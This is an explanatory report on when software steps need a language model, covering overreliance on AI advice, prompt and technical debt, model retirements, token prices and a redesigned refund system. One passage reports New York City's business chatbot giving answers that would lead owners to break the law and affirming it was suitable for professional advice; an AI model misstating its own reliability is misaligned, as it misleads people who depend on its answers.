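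Another approach is to have people decide before they see the advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. They also tried making people wait for the advice or click to see it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

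Deciding before seeing the AI's answer may also help people notice what it left out. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that engineers who start from an AI's list of hazards spend most of their effort checking that list and too little looking for hazards it omits. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort, but this is an assumption in a theoretical model, not a measurement. Siddique proposes that engineers write their own list first and then ask the AI what is missing.

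This uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save. If the clerk needs two minutes to work out a refund and 30 seconds to approve one, 1,000 emails take about 33 hours the first way and eight the second. A hospital might accept the extra time for a difficult diagnosis, but a shop that spent it on every refund would have little reason to buy the model. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that people often use AI because it is convenient and will resist remedies that remove the convenience.

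Explanations take less of the reviewer's time, but they help only if they make the answer easier to check. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. An explanation that made the AI's route easy to check reduced overreliance in hard mazes, but made little difference in easy ones, where people could already check the route themselves. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that other explanations sometimes increase doctors' trust in wrong recommendations. For the refund clerk, showing the delivery date and the relevant line of the policy beside the amount would probably work better than a paragraph on why the amount is fair.

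A shop can also measure its clerks' catch rate directly. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend too much on AI. The shop could add 100 wrong amounts to the queue over a month and count how many the clerk corrects. If the clerk corrects 60, d is roughly 60%, and the manager can calculate how many real errors get through. The drill takes some of the clerk's time, and the shop has to make sure it never pays a planted refund.

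### From reviewers to designers

All these experiments study people who receive an output and act on it. Researchers have not directly tested whether the findings explain why developers choose AI-centred designs. That explanation is most plausible when a developer asks a coding assistant for a design and accepts the answer. A needless model call in the design would resemble wrong advice, and a simpler method missing from it would resemble an event the aid failed to signal.

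Other design decisions are less like the task in Skitka's study, where students had ten seconds to react to a gauge while steering an aircraft. A developer who decides to use a model for refund amounts is predicting thousands of future outputs, and can test that prediction before anyone depends on it. To test whether Skitka's findings extend to design decisions, researchers could give developers a plan containing an unnecessary model call, tell half that it came from an AI and half that it came from a colleague, and compare how many in each group removed the call.

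### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The following March, reporters from the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY found that it gave answers that would lead businesses to break the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports answers stating that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers.

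The city kept the chatbot online and revised its notice to tell visitors to "always double-check" answers using the links provided and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city's own statements were inconsistent too, since the commissioner for small business had told a panel that month that the chatbot had "garnered trust".

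The people this chatbot served were especially poorly placed to catch its errors. A shop owner who knew the rule on cash would have had no reason to ask about it, and to one who didn't, a wrong answer looked the same as a right one. Checking an answer meant reading the city's web pages, the work the chatbot was supposed to save. Someone who checked every answer would have been protected from the errors, but would have gained little more than a search tool offers.

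Nobody seems to have published the error rate of New York City's business chatbot or counted the people who acted on its mistakes. Reporters chose their questions to test it, so its failures on those questions do not show how often it was wrong. A city spokesperson told Engadget that the chatbot had given thousands of people accurate answers, according to *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024). That could be true even if many other answers were wrong.

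Some of the questions had simple, fixed answers. For instance, the chatbot did not reliably state the correct minimum wage, which a city employee could have put on a web page and updated whenever it changed. If the city had published a list of common questions with answers that a lawyer had checked once, thousands of visitors would not have had to check those answers themselves. The list would not have covered unusual questions, but a language model might have helped visitors find the right page for those.

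The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city later improved some answers and seemed to limit which questions the chatbot would accept. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. By February 4, about 22 months after the first reports of its errors, the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended".

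By then the city had passed a law requiring an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the risks of its agencies' software and handle complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026, and the budget includes $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign that the office existed yet.

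## What does a language-model component cost to run and maintain?

The refund shop has to keep paying for tokens, reviewing the model's output, and maintaining the system as its policy, its customers' emails and the model change. For a small shop, tokens may be the smallest of these costs. At 50 emails a day, the five-call version would cost about $18 a year in tokens on GPT-6 Luna, while one day of a developer's time would cost several hundred dollars.

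### Why learned components add to technical debt

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the idea of technical debt in 1992. He compared a shortcut to a loan, because the team gets its software sooner but every later change becomes slower or riskier. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that systems that learn from data accumulate this debt especially easily, because they need all the upkeep of ordinary software and also have problems of their own. They accepted that a team may have good reasons to take on debt to move quickly, but warned that the debt grows if nobody fixes the shortcuts.

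Most of the extra problems arise because nobody wrote the system's behaviour down as rules. If a programmer edits the date rule in the refund system, anyone who reads the code can see which refunds will change. A learned model mixes all its inputs together, so changing one can alter how it uses the others. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything", and apply it to settings and training data too. Prompts work in much the same way, so adding a sentence about loyal customers could affect refunds for everyone else.

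Quick fixes can make this worse. Suppose the shop's first prompt sometimes labels exchanges as refunds, and a developer adds an instruction to a later prompt to catch these errors. The later prompt now depends on the first one's mistakes. If the first prompt improves, the later one may start treating real refunds as exchanges. Sculley and colleagues call a series of such fixes a correction cascade, and warn that it can reach a point where improving any single part makes the whole system worse.

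Other people may also start to depend on the output without telling the developers. The shop's marketing team might count the labels each month for a report on which products customers send back. If the developers then split "refund" into two labels, they would break that report.

Ordinary tests do not catch all of this, because they check fixed inputs while the world changes. Sculley and colleagues also recommend monitoring the live system, for example by comparing how often it predicts each label with how often each label actually occurs. They also suggest limiting the system's actions and alerting a person when it reaches a limit. If the share of emails labelled as refunds jumped from 40% to 60% overnight, somebody at the shop should look into it, because the cause could be the model or a faulty batch of kettles.

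*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* draws on its authors' experience at one company and doesn't measure how often these problems occur or what they cost. Ordinary code can also go badly wrong with age. One of the paper's own examples is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code still in its system.

The argument also counts against one of the simpler methods, training a small classifier on the shop's past emails. The shop would have to maintain the training data and retrain the classifier when customers' habits changed. With a language model, the provider handles the training, but the shop loses control over when the model changes.

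### Prompt debt

*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) uses the term "prompt debt" for the problems that build up when a team writes prompts by trial and error and leaves them in a product. The prompts have no owner, tests or documentation. They contain phrases whose purpose nobody remembers, such as "IMPORTANT!!!", and they may work well only with the model version the team used.

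Prompts need documentation even though they are in plain English, because the only way to find out whether an old sentence still makes any difference is to remove it and run the system on many cases.

In one incident Dingler describes, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in May 2025 without review. A system prompt contains standing instructions that go to the model with every conversation. After the change, Grok began to bring politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring review of changes, which Dingler equates with the version control that programmers already use for code. But xAI said it already had a review process, which someone had circumvented, so it mainly needed to enforce that process better.

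A model update can also change how a product behaves when nobody has edited the prompt. Dingler cites a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in which GPT-4's accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 84% with the March 2023 version to 51% with the June version. A few lines of ordinary code do this perfectly, so the result is weak evidence of how useful GPT-4 was for suitable work. More relevant to software teams, the June version also put formatting marks around the code it wrote, and programs that expected plain code could no longer run it. Even if the code itself was as good as before, each affected team had to make a fix.

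### When a provider retires a model

A team can avoid unexpected model changes by requesting a dated version of a model, which stays the same, instead of a general name such as "gpt-5-mini", which the provider can point to a newer version. This works until the provider retires the dated version. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the retirement dates for its Claude models.

| Model | Date of version | Notice to developers | Retirement | Age at retirement |
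|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | February 19, 2026 | April 20, 2026 | 25 months |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | October 2024 | December 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | October 28, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 12 months |

Developers had about two months' notice for the Haiku models and nearly four for Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's schedule is similar. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on December 11, 2026, when they are 16 months old. *Deprecation notice*, an OpenAI email that a developer reposted on OpenAI's forum, announced shutdowns of other models over the following three to six months. At this rate, a team that uses one model can expect to replace it every year or two, with more frequent replacements if it uses several.

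A system that still uses a retired model stops working. Make, which lets customers connect online services without writing code, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Some of those customers may never have thought they were maintaining software.

Changing the model's name in a program takes a minute, but the team then has to find out whether its prompts still work, whether the new model accepts the same settings, and what it will cost. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer using GPT-5 mini asked whether OpenAI would recommend a replacement in the same price range other than GPT-5.4 mini, and whether it would be safe to switch from the model name that includes a date to the general one.

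Providers retire development tools as well as models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that the company announced on June 3, 2026, that it would shut down Agent Builder, a visual tool for designing agents, on November 30. OpenAI had launched it only in October 2025. Teams that had built systems in it had to move to one of two other OpenAI products or rebuild elsewhere.

Anthropic says it retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that this forces people who value a particular model to switch. Retirement dates may be getting later, since Anthropic has promised to keep some of its current models until at least September 2027. A company can avoid these forced switches by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, but it would then have to maintain the computers that run the model and decide for itself when to upgrade.

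Forced migration can have benefits. The replacement model is often more accurate or cheaper, and while testing it a team may find old workarounds it can delete, as the Bloomberg team did. Ordinary code also needs migration, which was the purpose of Bloomberg's whole project, but Bloomberg's repositories contained large programs that depended on many outside libraries. A function that compares two dates depends on very little and could run for a decade without attention.

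### Testing a new version

To check whether a component still works with a new model or prompt, a team needs an evaluation set, a collection of cases with known correct answers. Dingler points out that every run costs money, because the number of model calls is the number of cases times the number of repeats times the number of calls per case. Repeats are needed because the output varies from run to run. If the refund shop tested the five-call version on 500 emails, five times each, it would make 12,500 calls, which would cost $2.50 on GPT-6 Luna and $250 on GPT-6 Astra.

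According to Dingler, this bill is the main reason teams test prompts too little, since tests of ordinary code cost almost nothing to run. Nobody has tested that explanation, and it is not very convincing at Luna's price. Preparing the tests costs more than running them. If a clerk earning $30 an hour needs two minutes to work out the correct refund for each email, 500 answers cost $500. The shop has to redo some of that work whenever its refund policy changes, and add new emails as customers begin to write about different problems.

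Even 500 test emails are too few to detect a small change in accuracy. A system that is right 98% of the time would make about 10 mistakes on them, but it could easily make 7 or 13 by chance. If a new version made 13, the shop would not know whether it was worse.

AI can do some of the upkeep. Dingler tried a program that uses a language model to rewrite a prompt repeatedly and keeps the version that scores best. When the prompt was used to rate the severity of eight support tickets, the number rated correctly rose from six to seven, but eight tickets are too few to establish an improvement. The winning prompt included leftover reasoning from the model that wrote it and a guideline that broke off in the middle, and the process detected neither fault. One ticket, which no prompt rated correctly, was on the border between two severity levels, so a person would have had to clarify the rule before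 better wording could help.

### Failures, updates and rate limits

When a live system gives poor answers, the team also has to find out which step caused them. Ge and colleagues describe this problem in Claude Research, an Anthropic system in which a lead agent sends other agents to search for information. Users reported that it missed easy-to-find facts. Anthropic's team could not tell whether the agents had searched for the wrong words, chosen poor sources or used a tool that failed, so it added software to record what the agents did. A shop that kept such records when handling refunds would have to store them securely, because they would contain customers' emails.

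Updating Claude Research was difficult too, because some agents were always in the middle of a long task. Anthropic ran the old and new versions side by side and moved users over gradually. A workflow that handles a refund email in a few seconds would not need this, which is one reason a fixed sequence of steps is easier to maintain than an agent.

Providers also set rate limits on the requests and tokens a customer can send per minute. With the five-call version, the payments service that handles a million emails a day would make about 3,500 calls and use more than four million tokens a minute, and more at busy times. If it exceeds its limit, the provider rejects the extra requests, so the developers need code that queues them and tries again later. They also have to decide what happens to refunds when the provider's service is down. The one-call version needs the same safeguards but can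 handle five times as many emails before reaching the limit.

### What developers admit in code comments

Programmers often leave notes in their code about work they have put off, such as "TODO: fix this properly". Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt and can search for it in public projects.

In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) examined 93,142 Python files that used LangChain, a popular framework for managing prompts, or language models from companies such as OpenAI. Other researchers had collected the files by January 2024. After removing duplicates and irrelevant text, Aljohani and Do had 340,840 comments. Developers admitted technical debt in 6,042 of them (1.8%), and Aljohani and Do classified a sample of 998 by hand.

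| Subject of the comment | Share of the 998 |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 6.6% |
| Model settings, such as how random the output is | 4.5% |
| Frameworks such as LangChain | 4.3% |
| Cost | 2.1% |
| Further training of the model, or examples in the prompt | 0.6% |

Prompt problems were the largest of the five categories of debt specific to language models, but those categories together made up only 18% of the sample. Most of the debt that developers admitted in these files could have appeared in any software. In the cost category, one developer planned to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo because it cost a tenth as much as the model the project used.

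Developers acknowledged technical debt in 2.4% of comments in files that used only LangChain, compared with 1.7% in files that used only OpenAI's library. LangChain may not have caused the difference, because teams may choose it for more complicated projects. The files are almost three years old, and the models and frameworks have changed greatly since.

Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, compared 477 public projects, with 159 in each of three groups.

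| | Language-model projects | Other machine-learning projects | Projects without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time to a project's first such comment | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
| Debt comments that developers later removed | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |
| First debt comment in a file, later removed | 4.2% | 2.8% | 4.2% |

Language-model projects had about as much admitted technical debt as other machine-learning projects, and somewhat more than projects without AI. They stayed free of it for more than twice as long as the other machine-learning projects. Developers almost never removed the first debt in a file, and the figure was identical for projects without AI. Selvanayagam and colleagues emphasise this finding and suggest that language-model projects become locked into their early designs, but it applies to software in general.

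The method has serious weaknesses. A program identified the comments, and when the researchers checked 377 of those from language-model projects, 44% turned out not to be debt. At that error rate, the true figure for those projects would be about 2.2%, not 3.95%. The researchers report no such check for the other two groups, where the program may have been more or less accurate, so the gap between 3.95% and 3.23% could come from the program's mistakes.

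The figures on timing are even less certain. Projects in the language-model group began after November 2022, and the researchers finished collecting data in early November 2025, about 1,100 days later. Yet they report that the median file in this group went 1,144 days before its first debt comment, which is longer than the whole period. For machine-learning projects, the same measure was 10 days in an earlier study and 441 days in theirs, an increase they attribute to the projects' age. Because the measure depends so heavily on age, it is a poor way to compare young projects with old ones.

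Most of the 159 language-model projects were also tools for other developers, and only 58 were applications for end users. About 23% of the debt that could be linked to a stage of development concerned pretraining, which a team that rents a model never does. The comments about outside software that the developers could not control are more relevant to such a team. One comment read "No official tokenizer available for Claude 3", which meant the project had to find another way to count tokens.

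Dingler argues that studies of comments miss most prompt debt, because developers cannot admit to a problem they have not noticed. A team without an evaluation set, for example, gets no warning that a new model has made its refunds less accurate. The argument is plausible but hard to check, and Dingler does not estimate how much debt is hidden. Neither comment study examined whether the projects needed a language model. A developer who writes "TODO: refine the prompt" above a model call that compares two dates has admitted that the prompt needs work, but not the larger problem that the task does not need a model.

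### How fast prices are falling

The strongest economic argument for AI-centred designs is that models are rapidly becoming cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year. They compared the lowest price of reaching fixed scores at different dates on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

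Prices do not fall equally fast for every task. When a model first reaches a given score, the price of that score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. A cheap older model can probably already sort refund emails, so a shop that uses one should expect a decline closer to the slower rate, which would still cut a bill of $1,000 a day to about $210 after a year.

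Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at roughly five- to tenfold a year. It also cites research that found the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics questions and about threefold on another. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that test scores are an imperfect guide to what people pay for AI in practice. A commenter on their article argued that the cost of a finished piece of work, including retries and human review, would fall much more slowly.

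### Why the total bill can still rise

A company's bill is the price per token, times the number of tokens it uses on each task, times the number of tasks. A lower price per token can encourage the company to use more tokens on each task and to run more tasks.

Suppose the payments service spends $1,000 a day on the five-call version, and the price then falls 13-fold. The same work would cost about $77 a day. But the developers might decide they can now afford an agent that makes 20 calls per email and averages 6,000 tokens per call instead of 1,200. Each email would then use 20 times as many tokens, and the bill would be about $1,540 a day.

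Companies also tend to move to better models instead of paying less for the performance they had last year. *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the tests had stayed flat or risen, because newer and larger models offset the fall in the price of reaching a given score. New models also come out often. According to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, OpenAI released updates to its GPT-6 family on September 29, October 26 and November 17, 2026.

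Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. The software company CatalystNeuro applies it to language models in its post *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026). At a thirtieth of last year's price, people begin to pay for work they would never have paid for before, such as having a model read every paper on a scientific topic.

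Spending has grown even as prices fell, and some companies overspent on AI tools in 2026. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled and that OpenAI's own spending on AI coding had risen sharply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year. That figure is only an indirect sign of what customers pay, because it includes the cost of developing new models.

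A rising bill is not evidence that a design relies too much on language models. The extra tokens could be well worth their cost if the payments service's agent resolved enough difficult cases that clerks used to handle. The Jevons paradox also doesn't apply to a step whose volume is fixed. The shop will look up one order per email however cheap the calls become, so the cost of using a model for that step will fall towards zero.

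The work of maintaining that step will not fall as fast as token prices. If prices drop 13-fold, the shop with 50 emails a day saves about $17 a year. It still has to replace the model when the provider retires it, update the evaluation set and investigate wrong matches. Better coding agents may shorten all three jobs, but a database query would need none of them. Lower prices also make the step easier to overlook, since nobody is likely to question a charge of a dollar or two a year.

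## How can a project decide which steps need a model?

Companies that sell language models also publish advice on when to use them. In the best-known guide, published in December 2024, Anthropic advised developers to find the simplest solution possible and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. It said that one well-prepared model call is usually enough for many applications. It also warned that frameworks can make extra complexity tempting, and suggested that developers start by calling the model directly.

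The advice is more credible because it seems to go against the interests of a company that charges by the token. But Anthropic also gains when customers' projects succeed, since customers stop buying tokens for projects that fail. The advice is also narrower than it sounds, because it is for developers who are already building with a language model, and every pattern in the guide involves at least one. Anthropic does accept ordinary methods for some steps. For example, it suggests that a traditional classifier can sometimes route each request to the right process.

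### What later guides recommend

Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide for businesses, still recommends starting simple, but its starting point is now a single-purpose agent. Anthropic advises against relying on one agent when the answer must be perfect on the first try every time, and suggests several agents for the highest accuracy. For a refund calculation that must be right every time, ordinary code would be better than one agent or several.

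In April 2025, OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* listed three kinds of work that suit an agent: decisions that need judgement, rules too tangled to maintain, and tasks that depend heavily on unstructured text. If a project doesn't clearly fit any of these, "a deterministic solution may suffice". OpenAI's example of a decision that needs judgement is refund approval, which fits a shop whose staff weigh each customer's circumstances but not one whose policy depends only on dates.

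OpenAI also recommends building a prototype with the most capable model at every step, then trying smaller models to see if the results are still acceptable. This is a quick way to learn whether the task is possible. The trials stop at smaller models, but a team could also test a plain function in the model's place.

Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system*, last reviewed in May 2026, advises developers to ask whether predefined steps can complete the task and whether a model needs to direct them. Predictable work may be cheaper without an agent. But the guide's examples of such work are summarising, translating and classifying feedback, which often still use a model. The guide also claims that only an agent can query a database to find an order's status, but online shops did this for decades before language models existed.

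These guides are therefore more useful for choosing between a workflow and an agent than for deciding whether a step needs a model. Microsoft's advice to write a function wherever possible applies more directly to the second decision.

### Having a model write the code

*Compiled AI* (April 2026) reports tests of a system in which a model writes code at build time. XY.AI Labs, the company that built the system, ran the tests with co-authors at Stanford, Cornell and Harvard. In each of 400 tasks, the system had to choose the right function for a request in plain English and fill in its inputs. Claude Opus 4.5 used about 9,600 tokens to generate the code once, while calling the model directly used 552 tokens per request, so the two approaches break even on tokens at about 17 requests.

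The generated code was right on 384 of the 400 tasks, and validation caught the 16 failures before the code went into use. A typical run took 4.5 milliseconds, compared with two seconds for a model call. But the break-even figure counts only tokens, not the time people spend specifying the workflow, reviewing the code and maintaining it. It also holds only if the same code can handle later requests, which a benchmark of 400 separate tasks tests only weakly.

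The second test used 5,680 invoices, with poor scans and many different layouts. Code that searched for fixed text patterns got 20.3% of the key fields right, compared with 80.0% for Opus. In a third version, code controlled the order of the steps and called Opus only to extract the fields. This matched the Opus version on the key fields and did better on the individual lines of each invoice (80.4% against 74.5%). Replacing the model entirely with text patterns would have been a bad mistake, but the test did not include a smaller model trained to read invoices, which would have been a stronger baseline.

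Generated programs may rarely need a model at run time. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 627 programs that models had written for tasks on websites such as an online shop and a forum. Thirteen of the programs (2.1%) contained a model call, and 11 (1.8%) made one when they ran. The researchers had told the models to prefer ordinary code, and a model wrote a new program for each task, so these figures do not show that 98% of such tasks need no model at all. A system that reads customers' emails would probably need run-time calls more often.

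A developer can also limit what the model is allowed to write. In *PlanCompiler*, independent researcher Harikumar (2026) had a model choose from a fixed set of building blocks and fill in their settings. Ordinary code then checked the plan, including whether each block's output fitted the next block's input, and assembled the program. On one set of 50 tasks, this system succeeded 44 times, compared with 26 for Claude Sonnet and 20 for GPT-4.1 when they wrote the code freely. Over all 300 tasks, it cost $0.36, compared with $18.39 for Claude and $2.14 for GPT-4.1.

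Harikumar designed both the tasks and the blocks, and none of the systems could correct a program after seeing it fail, which coding agents now routinely do. The restrictions also allowed some errors. The model sometimes used a more flexible database block instead of the one for calculating totals, and produced a table without a required column.

### Letting code control the order

Even when a task needs judgement at several points, code can enforce the order of the steps. In *SIGIL*, Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) studied written procedures that agents are supposed to follow. One, for health records, requires an agent to confirm that a privacy contract is in place before it sends patient data to an outside company. A model has to judge whether a text contains patient data, but code can block the transfer until the contract check is complete.

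The University of Michigan researchers used a model to turn 11 such procedures into programs. When four models read the instructions and decided the order of the steps themselves, they met between 26.2% and 54.0% of the requirements on average. When programs generated by Claude Opus 5 controlled the order, all four met 100%. GPT-5 graded the runs against requirements that experts had reviewed.

Much of this improvement follows from the design, because a program that always runs a check cannot skip it. Meeting the requirements also doesn't guarantee that the model correctly judges whether a text contains patient data. Scores on a separate benchmark of completed tasks are more informative, and the programs raised them by 3.5 to 35.7 percentage points. The programs reduced token use by 21% to 45% for three of the models but more than doubled it for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, which had often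 stopped before finishing the procedure.

### Turning an agent's repeated work into a workflow

When nobody knows the right steps in advance, a team can start with an agent, then write down the steps that work. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system at Microsoft that does this for tens of thousands of cloud-network incidents a month. An agent investigates each new kind of incident and asks a person before changing anything, while the system records what the agent does.

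A procedure can become a workflow in which a model only interprets or classifies information after at least ten successful runs, if at least 90% of them used the same sequence of actions. Fixed rules can replace the model after at least 50 successful runs of that workflow, if the model's classifications were at least 99% consistent. The rules have to cover every variation seen so far and pass tests without the model, and a person has to review them.

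Over eight months, the share of runs handled by workflows with no model calls rose from zero to about 45%. Another 30% used a model for particular steps, and agents handled the remaining 25%. The cost per incident fell by more than 70%, even as the number of incidents doubled.

Malik had no comparison group, but the change in the mix is large enough to explain the saving. An agent run uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, and a run with a few model steps uses 1,000 to 5,000. If 30,000 and 3,000 are typical, the average run at the end would use 0.25 × 30,000 + 0.30 × 3,000 = 8,400 tokens, 72% less than an agent run.

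The thresholds are low for work where errors have serious consequences. Ten successes in a row are as weak a form of evidence as the shop's ten demonstration emails, and even 50 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%. Malik therefore also relies on being able to put a model back into a workflow. When a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, one fixed workflow could no longer read it, so the system used a model in that workflow again until it had run without errors for a while.

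That failure was easy to detect because the workflow stopped working. The system restores the model after a failed run, a safety violation or a failed test, but a rule that runs without errors and gives a wrong answer might cause none of these.

### Keeping a model for unfamiliar cases

*AUTO* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes Auto, a program that records an agent's answers and looks for code that reproduces them. Auto uses the code only if it matches enough of the recorded answers. In one case, Auto's test rejected a model-proposed program that gave the same answer to every input. Jaber and Jaber, whose company RightNow AI built Auto, also tested a way to catch unfamiliar inputs before the code answers them.

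A guard then compares each new message with the recorded ones by the three-letter sequences they contain. If the message is too different, the guard sends it to a language model instead. Auto records the model's answer and uses it to build the next version of the code.

Of 560 recorded steps, 87.1% gave the same output whenever they received the same input. Classification was fully consistent, but summary writing was consistent only 17.5% of the time. Two matching runs were enough to count as consistent, which is a weak test. A step that gives an odd answer once in 20 runs would still pass a two-run test about 90% of the time.

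Jaber and Jaber then ran Auto on 300 support messages and introduced new kinds of messages at three points. They estimated that sending every message to the original agent would have cost $0.0177.

| Guard | What handled unfamiliar messages | Total cost | Code's answers that differed from the intended label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | A model with generic instructions | $0.0078 | 48.9% |
| Stricter | A model with generic instructions | $0.0334 | 28.4% |
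| Stricter | The original agent | $0.0028 | 53.8% |

With the loose guard, code answered 272 of the 300 messages at almost no cost, but nearly half of its answers were wrong. For instance, it labelled 32 security reports as ordinary bugs. The stricter guard reduced the errors. However, the generic model's answers did not use the labels Auto required, so Auto could not learn from them and the bill was almost twice the estimate for using no code.

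Jaber and Jaber present the third run as the successful one because the code agreed with the original agent on 96.9% of the messages that Auto had already recorded. Yet that run had the highest share of answers that differed from the intended labels. The agent had only three labels for messages that needed six, and Auto's code reproduced the agent's wrong answers along with its right ones.

The 300 messages were also designed for the test and included only 56 different texts. The results are better evidence of how such a system can fail than of how much it would save.

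### When does removing a call pay for itself?

If ordinary code replaces a model call, the number of decisions needed to recover the cost of building it is

build cost ÷ saving per decision.

In Jaber and Jaber's test, one classification call to GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.0000556. A replacement that costs $500 to develop and nothing to run would pay for itself after about 9 million decisions. The payments service would get there in nine days, but the shop with 50 emails a day would need almost 500 years. At GPT-6 Astra's price of 2 cents per call, the replacement would pay for itself after 25,000 decisions.

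This is much less favourable to ordinary code than the 17 requests in *Compiled AI*, because that calculation left out people's time. Coding assistants reduce the build cost, though, and a fair comparison also has to include errors. Suppose the model gets one refund in 10,000 wrong, each mistake costs the business $20, and ordinary code makes none. Avoiding those errors saves an average of $0.002 per decision, 36 times the price of the model call.

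| Build cost | What the saving includes | Decisions to break even | At 50 a day | At a million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | Price of the call | 9 million | 493 years | 9 days |
| $500 | Price and errors | 243,000 | 13 years | 6 hours |
| $10 | Price of the call | 180,000 | 10 years | 4 hours |
| $10 | Price and errors | 4,900 | 97 days | 7 minutes |

A build cost of $10 is plausible for the date rule, which a coding assistant can write and a programmer can check in a few minutes. It would be much too low for a classifier that needs thousands of labelled examples.

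Falling prices make it harder to recover the cost of replacing a model call. If the price of a call falls 4.7-fold a year, the slower of the rates that Roodman and Bye estimated, and the number of calls stays the same, all future fees total the current annual bill divided by ln 4.7, or about 65% of that bill. Spending $500 to replace a call that now costs less than about $770 a year would then never pay for itself through saved fees alone.

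Upkeep can matter more than fees for a small project. If retesting after each model retirement costs the shop $250 a year, removing its only model call would recover $500 in about two years. Removing one of several calls would save less, because the shop would still have to retest the others.

The savings may therefore not justify removing a cheap call, but there can be other reasons to remove it. The calls in Jaber and Jaber's test typically took 904 milliseconds, a delay nobody would notice in an emailed reply but a customer waiting at a checkout might. Consistency matters if two customers with the same delivery date should receive the same refund. Some organisations also have to explain their decisions. *Compiled AI* gives the example of a health insurer that uses a model to extract facts from a doctor's notes and ordinary code to decide on coverage, so it can trace each refusal to a specific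 rule.

### The refund system, redesigned

A sensible design for the shop with 50 emails a day makes one model call per email and leaves everything else to ordinary code or a clerk.

| Step | Choice | Reason | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the order number | Code lists every number in the shop's format; if there are several, the model call in the next step picks one | The format is fixed, and the system cannot invent a number | Many customers describe their order without giving a number |
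| Classify the request | A model picks from a fixed list that includes "unsure" and "asks for an exception" | Customers' wording varies, and the shop has no labelled emails | A keyword list or small classifier does as well on the same emails and is worth building |
| Look up the order | Code runs a database query and checks that the order belongs to the sender | An exact match is either right or missing | The records exist only as scanned documents |
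| Compute the amount | Code applies the date rule | The rule defines the correct answer | The policy gives staff discretion |
| Write the reply | Code fills in a template | A person can check the wording once | Many customers write back because the template did not answer them |
| Send the money | Code blocks any refund above the original payment and any second refund for the same item | A mistake costs money at once | Nothing, even with a better model |

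Only classification needs an experiment. The shop could collect ten days of emails, have a clerk label all 500, and use them to compare the model's accuracy with that of a keyword list written by a coding assistant. If the two differ by only a percentage point or two, the sample is too small to show which is more accurate, and the shop can choose whichever is easier to maintain.

Training a classifier would not be worth the effort yet, because at this volume the model call costs less than $4 a year on GPT-6 Luna. For the payments service, the same call costs $73,000 a year, so an equally accurate classifier would soon pay for itself. The clerk's corrections would gradually provide the labelled examples to train one.

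OpenAI's argument for using an agent applies to the exceptions. For a case like the parcel left with a neighbour, a clerk can set the delivery date and leave the rest to the code. If clerks decide dozens of such cases the same way, the shop can add a rule, much as Malik's system does with repeated incidents. An agent might be worth trying for missing parcels, where each case needs a different investigation. It could report what it finds without access to the refund tool.

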